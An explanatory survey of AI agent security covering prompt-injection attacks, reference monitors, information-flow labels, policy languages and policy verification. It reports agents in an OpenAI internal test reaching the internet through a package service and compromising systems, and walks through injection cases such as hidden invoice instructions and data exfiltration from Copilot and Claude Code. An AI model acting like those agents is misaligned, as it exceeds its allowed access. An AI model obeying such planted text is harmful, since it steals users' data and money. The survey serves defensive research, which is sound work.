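# Unsolved problems in securing AI agents: enforcing policies, verifying instructions and tracking information

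## How agents are attacked and how controls outside the model work

Agent security is the branch of computer security that deals with AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools in a loop. The user states the task in ordinary language. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to read or change something outside itself, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank account. Conventional software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either makes another call or returns a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to look through the latest emails for anything about a particular event and put a short account of it in a text file. The agent carries out this one request by searching the mailbox, retrieving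 messages and writing to the disk.

Much of what an agent reads comes from people it does not work for. For example, an accounts assistant at a small company can read the company mailbox, look up the supplier register, ledger and bank balance, make payments from the company's account, and send mail. Every Friday the owner asks it to pay the week's invoices and mail her a summary. To do this it must read the mailbox, and anyone who has the company's address can send mail there.

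### Why a stranger's text can steer an agent

At each turn of the loop, the model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, the invoices and the results of earlier calls. Markers can separate these parts, but the model processes them all in the same way, and nothing forces it to treat a sentence in an invoice only as information. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes this weakness to applications putting instructions and third-party data into one natural-language context with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

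Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts in an agent's input to change what the agent does. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In the indirect form, the user is honest, and the attacker plants the text in a source the agent will read later, to make it act against the user's wishes. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the indirect form as planted instructions that gain influence over the agent even though their source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

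SQL injection is an earlier attack that exploits the same confusion between data and instructions. An attacker types database code into a web form, and the database runs it because a careless program has pasted the form's contents into a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the cure was parameterised queries rather than better detection of malicious input. With a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the structure of the command first and inserts the user's input afterwards, when the database can no longer parse it as code. This depends on SQL having a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

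### Two attacks on the accounts assistant

Suppose a fraudster sends the company an email in the name of a real supplier. It contains a plausible invoice and a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The assistant reads the email, calls the payment tool as the owner asked, and fills in the fraudster's account number.

The attacker could also have tried to make the assistant do something the owner never requested. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates both routes with a banking agent. In one case, the user asks for a transfer to savings, but a planted command to ignore earlier instructions makes the agent pay a bill instead. In the other, the user wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false "correction" to the bill makes the agent calculate the wrong amount. The second route is harder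 to stop. The planted text doesn't have to look like a command, and removing tools from the agent doesn't help when, as *AttriGuard* (2026) points out, the attack uses the same tools that the user's task needs.

The wording of the owner's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted user requests into three groups by how much they leave open. Some give the action and all its details, some give the action but leave the details to be read from a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever the document calls for. Attacks succeeded far more often against the last group. "Pay the week's invoices" falls in the middle group, while "deal with my mail" would fall in the last.

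Criminals have begun to try prompt injection against email agents. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign on 22 October 2026 that sent financial controllers fake invoices for about $88,000. Human readers saw ordinary invoice fraud, but invisible characters in the same message instructed any email agent to forward it, with its PDF, to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack. Trent regards the technique as experimental so far, but ordinary invoice fraud already happens on a large scale. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, describes an August campaign of more than a million emails,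 written for human readers, that asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000 each.

The second attack on the accounts assistant leaks data but moves no money. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction in white text on a white background. It tells the assistant to include the bank balance and the list of outstanding debts in this week's summary and to send a copy to an outside "auditor". The assistant looks up the figures, writes the summary and sends it to the owner and the "auditor". The owner gets her summary as usual, so she has little reason to suspect anything.

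Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, once had a flaw that let attackers steal private information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how the attack worked. The attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt. When the user asked Copilot to summarise the message, the prompt made Copilot search for private information, encode it in invisible characters and put the result into a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. The paper classes all eleven of the real attacks it analyses as failures to control where information flows.

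### What the attacker can do

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker it faces, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the usual threat model for agents. The attacker knows how the whole system works, including the defence, and writes the content of at least one source that the agent reads. The attacker can also keep adjusting the attack until it succeeds, which is called an adaptive attack, but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules.

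An attacker can gain this kind of write access for very little money. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) sent €0.02 to a customer of the digital bank Bunq and put instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and delivered a phishing message.

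In the usual threat model, the developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted, and everything else is untrusted, including the agent's stored memory and other agents' output. Trusting the user's input is a simplification, because a user may paste in a stranger's text without checking it. Ma and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who does not know which defence is in use and sees only whether an attack worked. A defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a stronger one.

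The position paper goes further and treats the model as untrusted. The rules should hold whatever leads the model to request a forbidden action, whether that is a planted instruction, an ordinary mistake or an aim it acquired in training.

### Controls outside the model

A policy is a set of rules, stated outside the model, about which actions and movements of information are allowed. The reference monitor checks each requested action against the policy before the action takes effect. For the accounts assistant, the policy might permit payments only to accounts in the supplier register, require the owner's approval above €5,000, and permit mail only to the owner. When the model requests a payment to the fraudster, the monitor blocks it because the new account number is not in the register. The email's wording makes no difference, because the monitor never reads it. The monitor also blocks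 the copy to the "auditor", because mail can go only to the owner. An inflated bill from a registered supplier would still go through if it stayed under €5,000, because the monitor enforces only the rules in the policy.

The idea of a reference monitor goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues list its three requirements: the system must invoke the monitor on every access, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

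The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It includes the monitor, the policy, the operating system and whatever isolates the model from the rest of the machine. In the accounts example, it also includes the supplier register. If the assistant can edit the register, an attacker can send one email asking the assistant to add a supplier and a second email with that supplier's bill.

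The model stays outside the trusted computing base, and Christodorescu and colleagues explain why a second model would make a poor monitor. Suppose the monitor judges correctly 99 percent of the time. If each of an attacker's 100 attempts had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attackers do better than this because they can search for inputs that the monitor misjudges.

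Two principles guide the use of a monitor. Least privilege means that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. An assistant paying the week's invoices does not need the list of outstanding debts, and without access to the list it cannot leak it. Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every security-relevant action. Mediation was incomplete at OpenAI in 2026, when the company was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some safeguards in the models switched off. The environment restricted the agents' direct network connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could still make outside requests, and the agents used it to reach the internet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself, with no outside attacker directing them.

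In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system refuse by default whatever it has no explicit reason to permit. Payments, for example, would be checked against a list of approved payees, because a list of forbidden ones would never be complete.

An Android phone similarly controls each app's access to resources, such as files that belong to other apps. The developer chooses permissions from a fixed list, the user sees them at installation, and the operating system enforces them whatever the app's code does. The model in the accounts assistant corresponds to the app.

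### Labels, and where information may flow

Permissions determine whether the assistant may read the ledger and whether it may send email, but not whether it may put a figure from the ledger in a particular email. For that, engineers use information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, passes the labels on as the data is used, and blocks forbidden transfers.

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), supplied the mathematics. Her model has a set of labels, a relation A → B, meaning that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the label of combined data. For the accounts assistant four labels are enough. Each has a confidentiality part, public or secret, and an integrity part, trusted or untrusted. Information may move towards greater secrecy and towards lower trust, and never the other way. With public < secret and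 trusted < untrusted, the two rules are:

- (c₁, i₁) → (c₂, i₂) exactly when c₁ ≤ c₂ and i₁ ≤ i₂
- (c₁, i₁) ⊕ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), max(i₁, i₂))

| Label | Example | May flow to places labelled |
|---|---|---|
| public, trusted | the company's published address | any of the four |
| secret, trusted | the bank balance, the supplier register | secret and trusted; secret and untrusted |
| public, untrusted | a stranger's email | public and untrusted; secret and untrusted |
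| secret, untrusted | a summary that draws on both | secret and untrusted only |

Neither of the two middle labels may flow to the other, so a text that draws on the bank balance and a stranger's email must take the label above both, secret and untrusted. Denning derives this rule from consistency. A result must be at least as restricted as each of its inputs, or a program could remove the restrictions on a secret by adding zero to it. It needs no further restriction, because if each input may flow to some place separately, the combination may go there too.

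Destinations have labels too. The payment tool's payee field is labelled secret and trusted, so it cannot accept an account number from a stranger's email. An outside mail address is labelled public and untrusted, so the agent cannot send the bank balance there. The owner's inbox is labelled secret and untrusted, so it can receive everything, including her summary.

Applied strictly, these rules would also block legitimate work. The amount on a genuine invoice is untrusted because it comes from outside the company, so the agent could never pass it to the payment tool. Practical systems therefore need authorised exceptions. Endorsement treats some untrusted content as trusted for a stated purpose, as when the owner confirms an amount. Declassification releases some secret information, as when the company tells a supplier which of the supplier's bills it has paid.

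### Three open research problems

None of these controls is new. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which first appeared in May 2026, identifies three tasks that must be solved before the controls can make an agent secure.

The first is to separate instructions from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that incoming data cannot run as code. An agent has no fixed program to protect this way, because it often has to take new instructions from what it reads, such as a tool's documentation. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate the two, including special training. Even perfect separation would not stop the attack with the false account number, which works through data alone.

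The second task is to generate policies that someone can verify. An Android developer knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions once. Nobody can do the same for an agent, because each request sets a new task in loose language, and the permissions have to change with it. A person or a program must turn "pay the week's invoices" into exact rules, and if a language model does this, the monitor may end up enforcing the wrong rules.

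The third is to control information flow through the model. In an ordinary program, an engineer can follow a value from one variable to the next, but a language model mixes all its inputs, so in general the only safe label for its output combines the labels of all its inputs. Once the accounts assistant has read a stranger's email and the bank balance, everything it writes must be labelled secret and untrusted, even an account number it copied correctly from the supplier register. The monitor must then keep that number out of the payee field. Researchers call this label explosion, and designs such as CaMeL and FIDES try to limit it by controlling what reaches the model.

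## Turning a plain-language request into an enforceable policy

A reference monitor can enforce only exact rules, and requests in ordinary language rarely contain any. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-line task for an agent that controls a web browser: "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers store code and discuss problems on numbered pages called issues. The least-privilege policy for this task has three parts:

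- The agent may open the page for issue 745.
- The agent may write in the comment box on that page.
- The agent may not use anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

The user never mentioned the last rule, which follows from least privilege. The policy still doesn't settle which project the user means, and someone must establish this because GitLab numbers issues separately in each project. No rule covers the wording of the comment, so a hijacked agent could post an insult without breaking the policy. The policy also suits only this task. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access.

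The accounts assistant needs a longer policy. For "pay the week's invoices and mail me a summary", it might run as follows:

- The assistant may read the supplier register and any mail that arrived since last Friday.
- It may pay only accounts in the register, only amounts stated on invoices it has read, and only once per invoice.
- It needs the owner's approval for any payment above €5,000.
- It may send one email, to the owner.
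- It may not change the register.

Much of this means guessing what the owner meant. "The week's invoices" could be those that arrived this week or those due this week. Suppose she also has a standing instruction to pay only usual suppliers, to get anything else approved, and to keep sensitive figures out of email. A program can't evaluate words such as "usual" and "sensitive" until someone has specified what data they refer to.

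| Word in the request | What a program needs instead | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| "the week's" | a date field and two dates | the owner, by choosing arrival or due date |
| "invoices" | a test that separates bills from reminders and adverts | a fixed document format, or a model's judgement |
| "usual supplier" | a list, or a minimum number of past payments | the register, if the owner agrees that it settles the matter |
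| "approved" | a record of who approved which payment | an approval system that the agent cannot write to |
| "sensitive" | labels on particular files or figures | whoever set up the ledger |

A better model would not resolve every ambiguity in a request. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to summarise "urgent" emails. What counts as urgent depends on the user, so the system has to involve them.

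### What policy languages can express

The simplest policy languages judge one tool call at a time. Progent, a system from 2025, uses lists of allow and deny rules with conditions on a tool's arguments. Xiang and colleagues show such a rule that stops an agent from listing private code repositories. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, describes each request by its actor, action, resource and context. It permits a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

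Rules like these can't easily express a limit such as "only amounts stated on invoices it has read". Nobody knows the amounts when writing the policy, and the payment call doesn't include what the assistant read earlier. Other software would have to supply that history with each request.

Another option is to write the check as ordinary code. CaMeL, which runs a model-written plan through its own interpreter, can use a function that allows a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted. Code can compute almost anything, but for the same reason no general method can prove what an arbitrary piece of it will do.

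In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe policies as patterns over sequences of tool calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the pattern requires the agent to fetch the list of invoices and then pay Acme an amount that appears in that list. This blocks payments to other vendors, payments of invented amounts, and payments made before the agent has fetched the list.

FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, takes in more of the agent's history. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The policy is written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. In the following rules, the sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

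```
Tainted(e) :- FromOutside(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line marks anything from outside as tainted. The second passes the mark to whatever depends on a tainted event, through any number of steps. Similar rules spread the mark for secrets. Before an action takes effect, FORGE derives all the facts that follow from the recorded events and blocks the action if "Deny" is among them. In the accounts example, the message to the false "auditor" depends on both a stranger's email and the bank balance, so the last rule blocks it. The owner's copy goes through because her address is not external.

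| System | What a rule can refer to | Possible rule for the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | the tool and arguments of the current call | deny mail to any address except the owner's |
| Cedar | who is acting, the action, the resource, the context | forbid payments above €5,000 that lack an approval |
| CaMeL | whatever code can compute about the call and where its data came from | allow a payment if the account number came from the register |
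| Sapien | the order of calls and the values they returned | allow a payment only after the assistant has read an invoice for that amount |
| FORGE | all earlier events that may have influenced the action | deny outside mail influenced by both a stranger's text and a secret |

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on an agent that had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only protection was a warning in the agent's prompt, the agent leaked the plans in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it leaked them in none of the trials and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials are very few, since an attack that worked 30 percent of the time would still fail in all five about one time in six. FORGE's design is a better reason to trust the result,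 because its rules block such an email whatever the model does, provided that FORGE intercepts every email and records every influence.

They also ran a much larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. It covered 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. The baseline agent had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE's rules cut the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. But it also cut the share of tasks completed when no attack was present from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

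### When a policy matches a request

A monitor will faithfully enforce a wrong policy, so researchers need a test of whether the policy is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes one. Let N be the natural-language source and P the formal policy. P is correct if the two agree on every authorisation decision in every state the system can reach:

for every reachable state s and every action a, N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

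If P permits something that N forbids, an attacker has an opening. For example, a rule that allows payment to any account in the register would let the assistant pay a supplier who sent no invoice. P can also block legitimate work by forbidding something that N permits. A rule limited to mail from the past week would do this if the owner also meant an older invoice that falls due on Friday.

Nobody can run this test directly. A program can work out what P permits, but someone has to interpret N. People or models might disagree about whether "usual supplier" includes a contractor whom the company has hired twice, so any automated judge of whether P agrees with N will sometimes be wrong. The number of states is also an obstacle, because an agent can open any web address and combine its tools in sequences of any length.

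The paper therefore proposes three more modest goals, all of which are open research problems. The first, grounding, is to fix what the terms in N refer to. The second, checkability, is to restrict the form of N or P until the two can be compared reliably. The third is to limit how far P can differ from N during synthesis, the translation itself.

### Grounding the terms

A study of instructions for coding agents gives an idea of how much grounding there is to do. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined 64 popular software projects that contain instruction files for agents. They split the files into single statements and sorted them with the help of language models, and people reviewed a sample of 100. In their summary, 64 percent of the statements were policies, 83 percent involved system actions, and 74 percent depended on context that nobody could define in advance. Each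 percentage has a different base:

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all statements | 2,116 | |
| policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action | 1,361 | 64% of statements |
| policies whose violation would be visible in the system | 1,127 | 83% of policies |
| visible policies that need context from the project or task | about 830 | 74% of visible policies, 39% of all statements |

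The 83 percent also includes many rules about what files contain, such as a preferred way of writing code. Only 607 policies, or 45 percent, concern events that an operating system can check, such as running a command or opening a file.

"Never push to main directly" needs no further context, because it names both the command and the branch. "Run the full test suite before committing" can't be enforced until someone finds out which command runs the project's tests. "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved in the current session. Ninety-five percent of the rules about the order of events or the movement of data needed outside context. Most of the projects were recent and related to AI agents, so the figures may not apply to office work.

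Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the concrete rules, since it has already read the project. ActPlane lets the agent add rules but never weaken those the user or operator loaded beforehand, to keep a hijacked agent from loosening its own restrictions.

Grounding can also go wrong without producing an error message. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a music app with the rule that band members may download any track of an album. If the software stores "band member" as a role that each user either has or lacks, a member of any band can download the album. To apply the rule correctly, the software must record which band made the album and who belongs to that band. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports the same kind of mistake in a hospital setting, where "the assigned nurse" became any user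 with the role of nurse.

### Making the comparison reliable

Testing a policy on examples can miss most of its errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment from an earlier project, Text2NGAC, in which researchers planted errors in correct policies and ran the project's five tests on them. The tests caught 9.2 percent of the errors. The paper's own approach limits the model to filling in a template. A grammar keeps the model's output within that template, and a compiler with fixed rules builds the policy. This rules out badly formed policies, but the model can still fill in the template incorrectly.

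AutoCedar divides the comparison into pieces small enough to review. A model turns each sentence of the requirements into one short condition, and a person or another model approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, the software calculates two boundaries for each type of action. The "floor" contains the requests that the policy must permit, and the "ceiling" contains all those that it may permit. If L is the floor and U the ceiling, the policy P has to satisfy

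L ⊆ requests that P permits ⊆ U

The document leaves open whether to allow requests that fall between the floor and the ceiling. If it lists every permitted case, the floor and ceiling are the same. If it is unclear whether the list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

A model then writes the full policy, and Cedar's analyser checks it against both boundaries. The analyser translates the policies into logical formulas, so it covers every possible request. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the music app's ban on downloading embargoed tracks, the analyser found that the weakened policy would wrongly let a producer from outside the band download one. AutoCedar returns such examples to the model and indicates whether to tighten or loosen the policy, while the boundaries stay fixed.

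Other systems have a model review the translation. Palumbo and colleagues check that each requirement is covered by a rule and that each rule is justified by a requirement. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026), one model writes Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and another criticises them. On a medical benchmark, these policies covered much more of the source text than earlier hand-written checks did. Such reviews are easier to set up than AutoCedar's, but the reviewing model can misread a sentence in the same way as the one that wrote the policy.

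### How accurate are the translations?

No translator yet has a proven limit on how far its policies can differ from the source, but several 2026 studies have measured error rates. The largest comparison by Vatsa and colleagues used reference policies from 200 structured specifications, which a model had rewritten as ordinary English. A model that wrote the policy directly from the English produced an exact equivalent of the reference in 66 percent of cases, and the same model inside AutoCedar did so in 89 percent. This test is favourable because each English text began as a complete specification, unlike the owner's request to pay the week's invoices.

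The evaluation also used 316 access requests with known correct answers, derived from real requirements documents for a course registration system, a conference system and a hospital records system. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 correctly, while directly generated policies decided 109 correctly. Some failures occurred because the vocabulary the model had defined could not describe the request at all.

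Translating a request directly into a policy often drops a condition. *Structured Decomposition* found that the condition was missing from 60 percent of the rules that should have applied only to a resource's owner, and from 44 percent of those that depended on a status. Both errors make a policy too permissive. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), which tested requests to change an organisation's access rules, found that accuracy also fell as the wording became more abstract. Several models were almost perfect on simple requests that needed no context, but only the most capable models handled abstract requests reliably.

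A translated rule can be valid and still fail in use. Zheng and colleagues used a model to translate all 607 of the enforceable instructions into valid ActPlane rules, at about three cents each. In a separate test, a model translated a sample of 38 instructions, and the resulting rules detected 77 percent of the violations. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and accounted for 17 of the 18 cases in which ActPlane wrongly interfered with permitted work. Detection rose to 95 percent after one round of corrections, but the model had seen the violations that its first rules missed.

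### Letting a model write a policy for each request

Security engineers cannot write a new policy for every request while the user waits. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the policy before the agent starts and ordinary code enforces it. The policy writer receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer chooses to trust, such as the user's address book. It never reads incoming mail or web pages, so an attacker who controls only those cannot influence the policy.

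Isolation also keeps useful information from the policy writer. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy sensibly allows mail only to company addresses, but it also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line. An agent following it couldn't answer a message headed "server down" without adding the word to the subject. In a trial with 20 tasks, an agent with Conseca completed 12 on average, while an unrestricted agent completed 14.

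*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also criticizes Conseca, because it checks each action separately and a hijacked agent could therefore reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that are each allowed.

Sapien, which Tsai and Bagdasarian developed with Tiffany and Zhang, addresses part of this problem with its patterns over sequences of calls. To test its policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Across four models, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 65 percent of 212 attacks in the full test, about twice as many as a plain list of allowed tools. The agent completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one.

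Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a file or message, which exact rules can't judge. On Toolathlon, 16 percent of them succeeded because the model wrote a looser policy than it could have in Sapien's language, for example by restricting the agent to a folder when it needed only one file. The model also made some policies too strict. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database had "London Luxury". These figures cover attacks that researchers had listed in advance, which is a much weaker test than checking that N and P agree in every state.

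A vague request leads to a broad policy even if the model makes no mistake. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and an attacker called Bob has also written, Sapien permits a reply to either Bob. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that future versions ask the user which Bob they meant.

Policies developed from examples can be too strict. *ActGov* (2026) refines its rules using sample tasks and attacks. When its researchers applied the rules to unfamiliar kinds of task, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, requires a fixed policy before the agent starts instead of generating one for each request. This gives people time to check the policy, but it can't adapt to a task nobody foresaw.

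### What a proof about a policy covers

Before AutoCedar returns a policy, Cedar's analyser proves that the policy permits everything in the floors and, for the actions the ceilings cover, nothing outside them. The proof holds for every request that the system's vocabulary can describe, but it doesn't show that the floors and ceilings match what the organisation wanted. If the reviewer accepted the wrong meaning of "band member", the proof would still succeed. AutoCedar also builds boundaries only for actions that the document mentions, so it would miss a rule that permits some other action.

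In the test with 200 reference policies, AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, and each of these policies had passed every check. In 19 of those cases, the policy still permitted a different set of requests from the reference.

Proofs are more useful for narrow statements that a person can read and agree with. The owner of the small company may be unable to confirm that a whole policy reflects her wishes, but she can understand "the assistant never pays an account outside the register". A proof of that statement would cover every payment request, including ones nobody thought to test. Proofs also make later changes easier to judge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a new policy that allows only some of what the old one allowed still rules out everything the old one did.

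The proof would still depend on the register, which is part of the trusted computing base, and would not show whether the accounts listed there are genuine.

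## Checking every action against the policy

A rule such as "the assistant never pays an account outside the register" protects the company only if the monitor can recognise a payment, which depends on how the assistant pays. If it calls a payment tool, the request has a field for the account number, and the monitor can check that number against the register. If it operates the bank's website through a browser, the monitor may detect only mouse clicks and keystrokes. If it runs a script, the operating system detects a program opening a file and sending encrypted data to the bank's address. The owner would call all three a payment, but only the payment tool's request gives the monitor an account number it can use.

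Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why it is hard to close for agents. Conventional computers have layers, and each layer enforces the rules it has enough information to check. The operating system controls which programs can write to a folder, and the browser controls which websites receive a cookie. An agent turns a request in ordinary language directly into low-level actions, and no layer in between treats "pay a supplier" as a distinct operation. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore see a dilemma, because rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, but rules about intentions may not correspond to anything a monitor can check.

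Researchers have built monitors at four places:

| Where the check happens | What the monitor sees | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| the whole plan, in advance | every planned call, the order of the calls, and the source of each value | the actual values, and facts that may change before the call |
| the tool call | the tool's name and its exact arguments | what the tool does once it has started |
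| the web request | the site, the address and the contents of the request, whichever button the agent clicked | work on local files, and the purpose of a request that nobody has described |
| the operating-system call | files, programs and connections, including those that a script uses | the meaning of a text, and changes inside a database or online service |

### Checking the plan in advance

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the model-written plan, a short program, before it calls any tool. The software converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. It marks where the plan calls each tool and whether the arguments might come from an untrusted source. A model checker, a program that examines all paths through the map, then tests the plan against the policy.

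The policy uses temporal logic, which can express what must always hold and what must happen eventually. Two rules for the accounts assistant might be:

- AG(pay ⇒ payee_trusted)
- AG(pay ⇒ AF mail_owner)

A means "on all paths", G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point". The first rule requires every payment to use an account number from a trusted source. The second requires the assistant to email the owner after any payment. A monitor that checks one call at a time can't enforce the second rule, because it can refuse an action but can't make the agent perform one it has left out. The model checker can detect that the email is missing from the plan. CaMeLoT then describes the faulty path to the planning model and prompts it for a corrected plan.

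Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote seven rules, such as one requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket, and seven plans that each broke one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL's checks rejected one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often agents make such mistakes.

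A plan also leaves out facts that a monitor may need. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark. The other six depend on information available only at the time of the call, such as who can currently open a shared file, so CaMeL's interpreter still has to check them. CaMeLoT also can't determine how many times a loop will repeat, so it allows for any number and may reject a safe plan. On 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17, all of them legitimate. Many agents don't write a plan at all, because they choose each step after reading the result of the last one.

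### Checking tool calls and web requests

When an agent calls a tool, the monitor can see the actual values of the arguments. This is enough to check a tool that does one well-defined thing, such as making a payment. But coding agents usually also have a tool that runs any command the operating system accepts. Its argument is a line of text, which may start a script with hundreds of further steps. The monitor can read that line, but the effects depend on the script's contents and the files present when it runs.

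Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once had a gap of this kind, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2025. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but one of the commands it could run without asking could also send data out as a side effect. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker without asking the user. This is a clear example of incomplete mediation, because the approval step covered most ways of sending data out of the machine but missed one. The paper classifies the case under least privilege and information flow, which also apply because the agent had more commands than its task needed and no rule controlled where the keys went after the agent read them.

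For agents that work in a browser, *ceLLMate* (2025) checks web requests against the policy. Whatever the agent clicks or types, the browser has to send a request before anything changes on the website. The request for posting a comment on GitLab issue 745, for example, differs from the request for deleting the issue. ceLLMate intercepts all requests from the agent's browser session, so the page's layout doesn't matter and developers don't have to modify the agent. However, it needs a description of what each site's requests do. Christodorescu and colleagues note that ceLLMate relies on the sites' developers for this information, and that nobody has yet worked out how to derive the rules for web requests automatically from the user's task.

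A monitor that checks only a request's destination can miss a leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a flaw, since fixed, in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The network filter let the agent contact Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. A planted file could make the agent upload the user's documents to those servers, into the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic's replacement also checks that each request carries the credentials of the user's own session. The company now regards approving a site as permitting the use of every function the site offers.

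### Checking what programs ask of the operating system

Every program has to make a request to the operating system, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane into the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that handles these calls. ActPlane labels files and programs and passes the labels on. For example, a program that reads a password file takes on the file's label, and so does any program it starts. A rule can then block network connections from all programs with that label, whether the agent started them directly or through a script.

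Zheng and colleagues also tested three monitors that checked tool calls. These detected between 34 and 40 percent of violations, while ActPlane detected 77 percent in the same test. All four monitors performed about equally when an agent broke a rule directly in a tool call, so the difference came mainly from violations inside a script or another program. ActPlane slowed a set of typical agent tasks by 1.9 percent.

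The same experiment showed that agents comply more often when the monitor explains why it has stopped them. ActPlane names the rule and suggests what to do instead. After this feedback, the agent complied in 98 percent of the detected cases. When the researchers replaced the explanation with a general refusal, the figure fell to 31 percent.

In a separate test, the agent without protection did something unsafe in 106 of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. ActPlane prevented this in 78 of them. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, or changes inside a service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely.

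### Following a file's label in Tether

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, go further and let a command run before deciding whether to keep its effects. They published the system in November and explain it with an agent that has access to a company's server inventory, a sensitive file. The agent may use the inventory for checks on its own machine and may upload a harmless status report to GitHub. It must not upload the inventory. The agent proposes three commands:

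1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
3. Upload the report.

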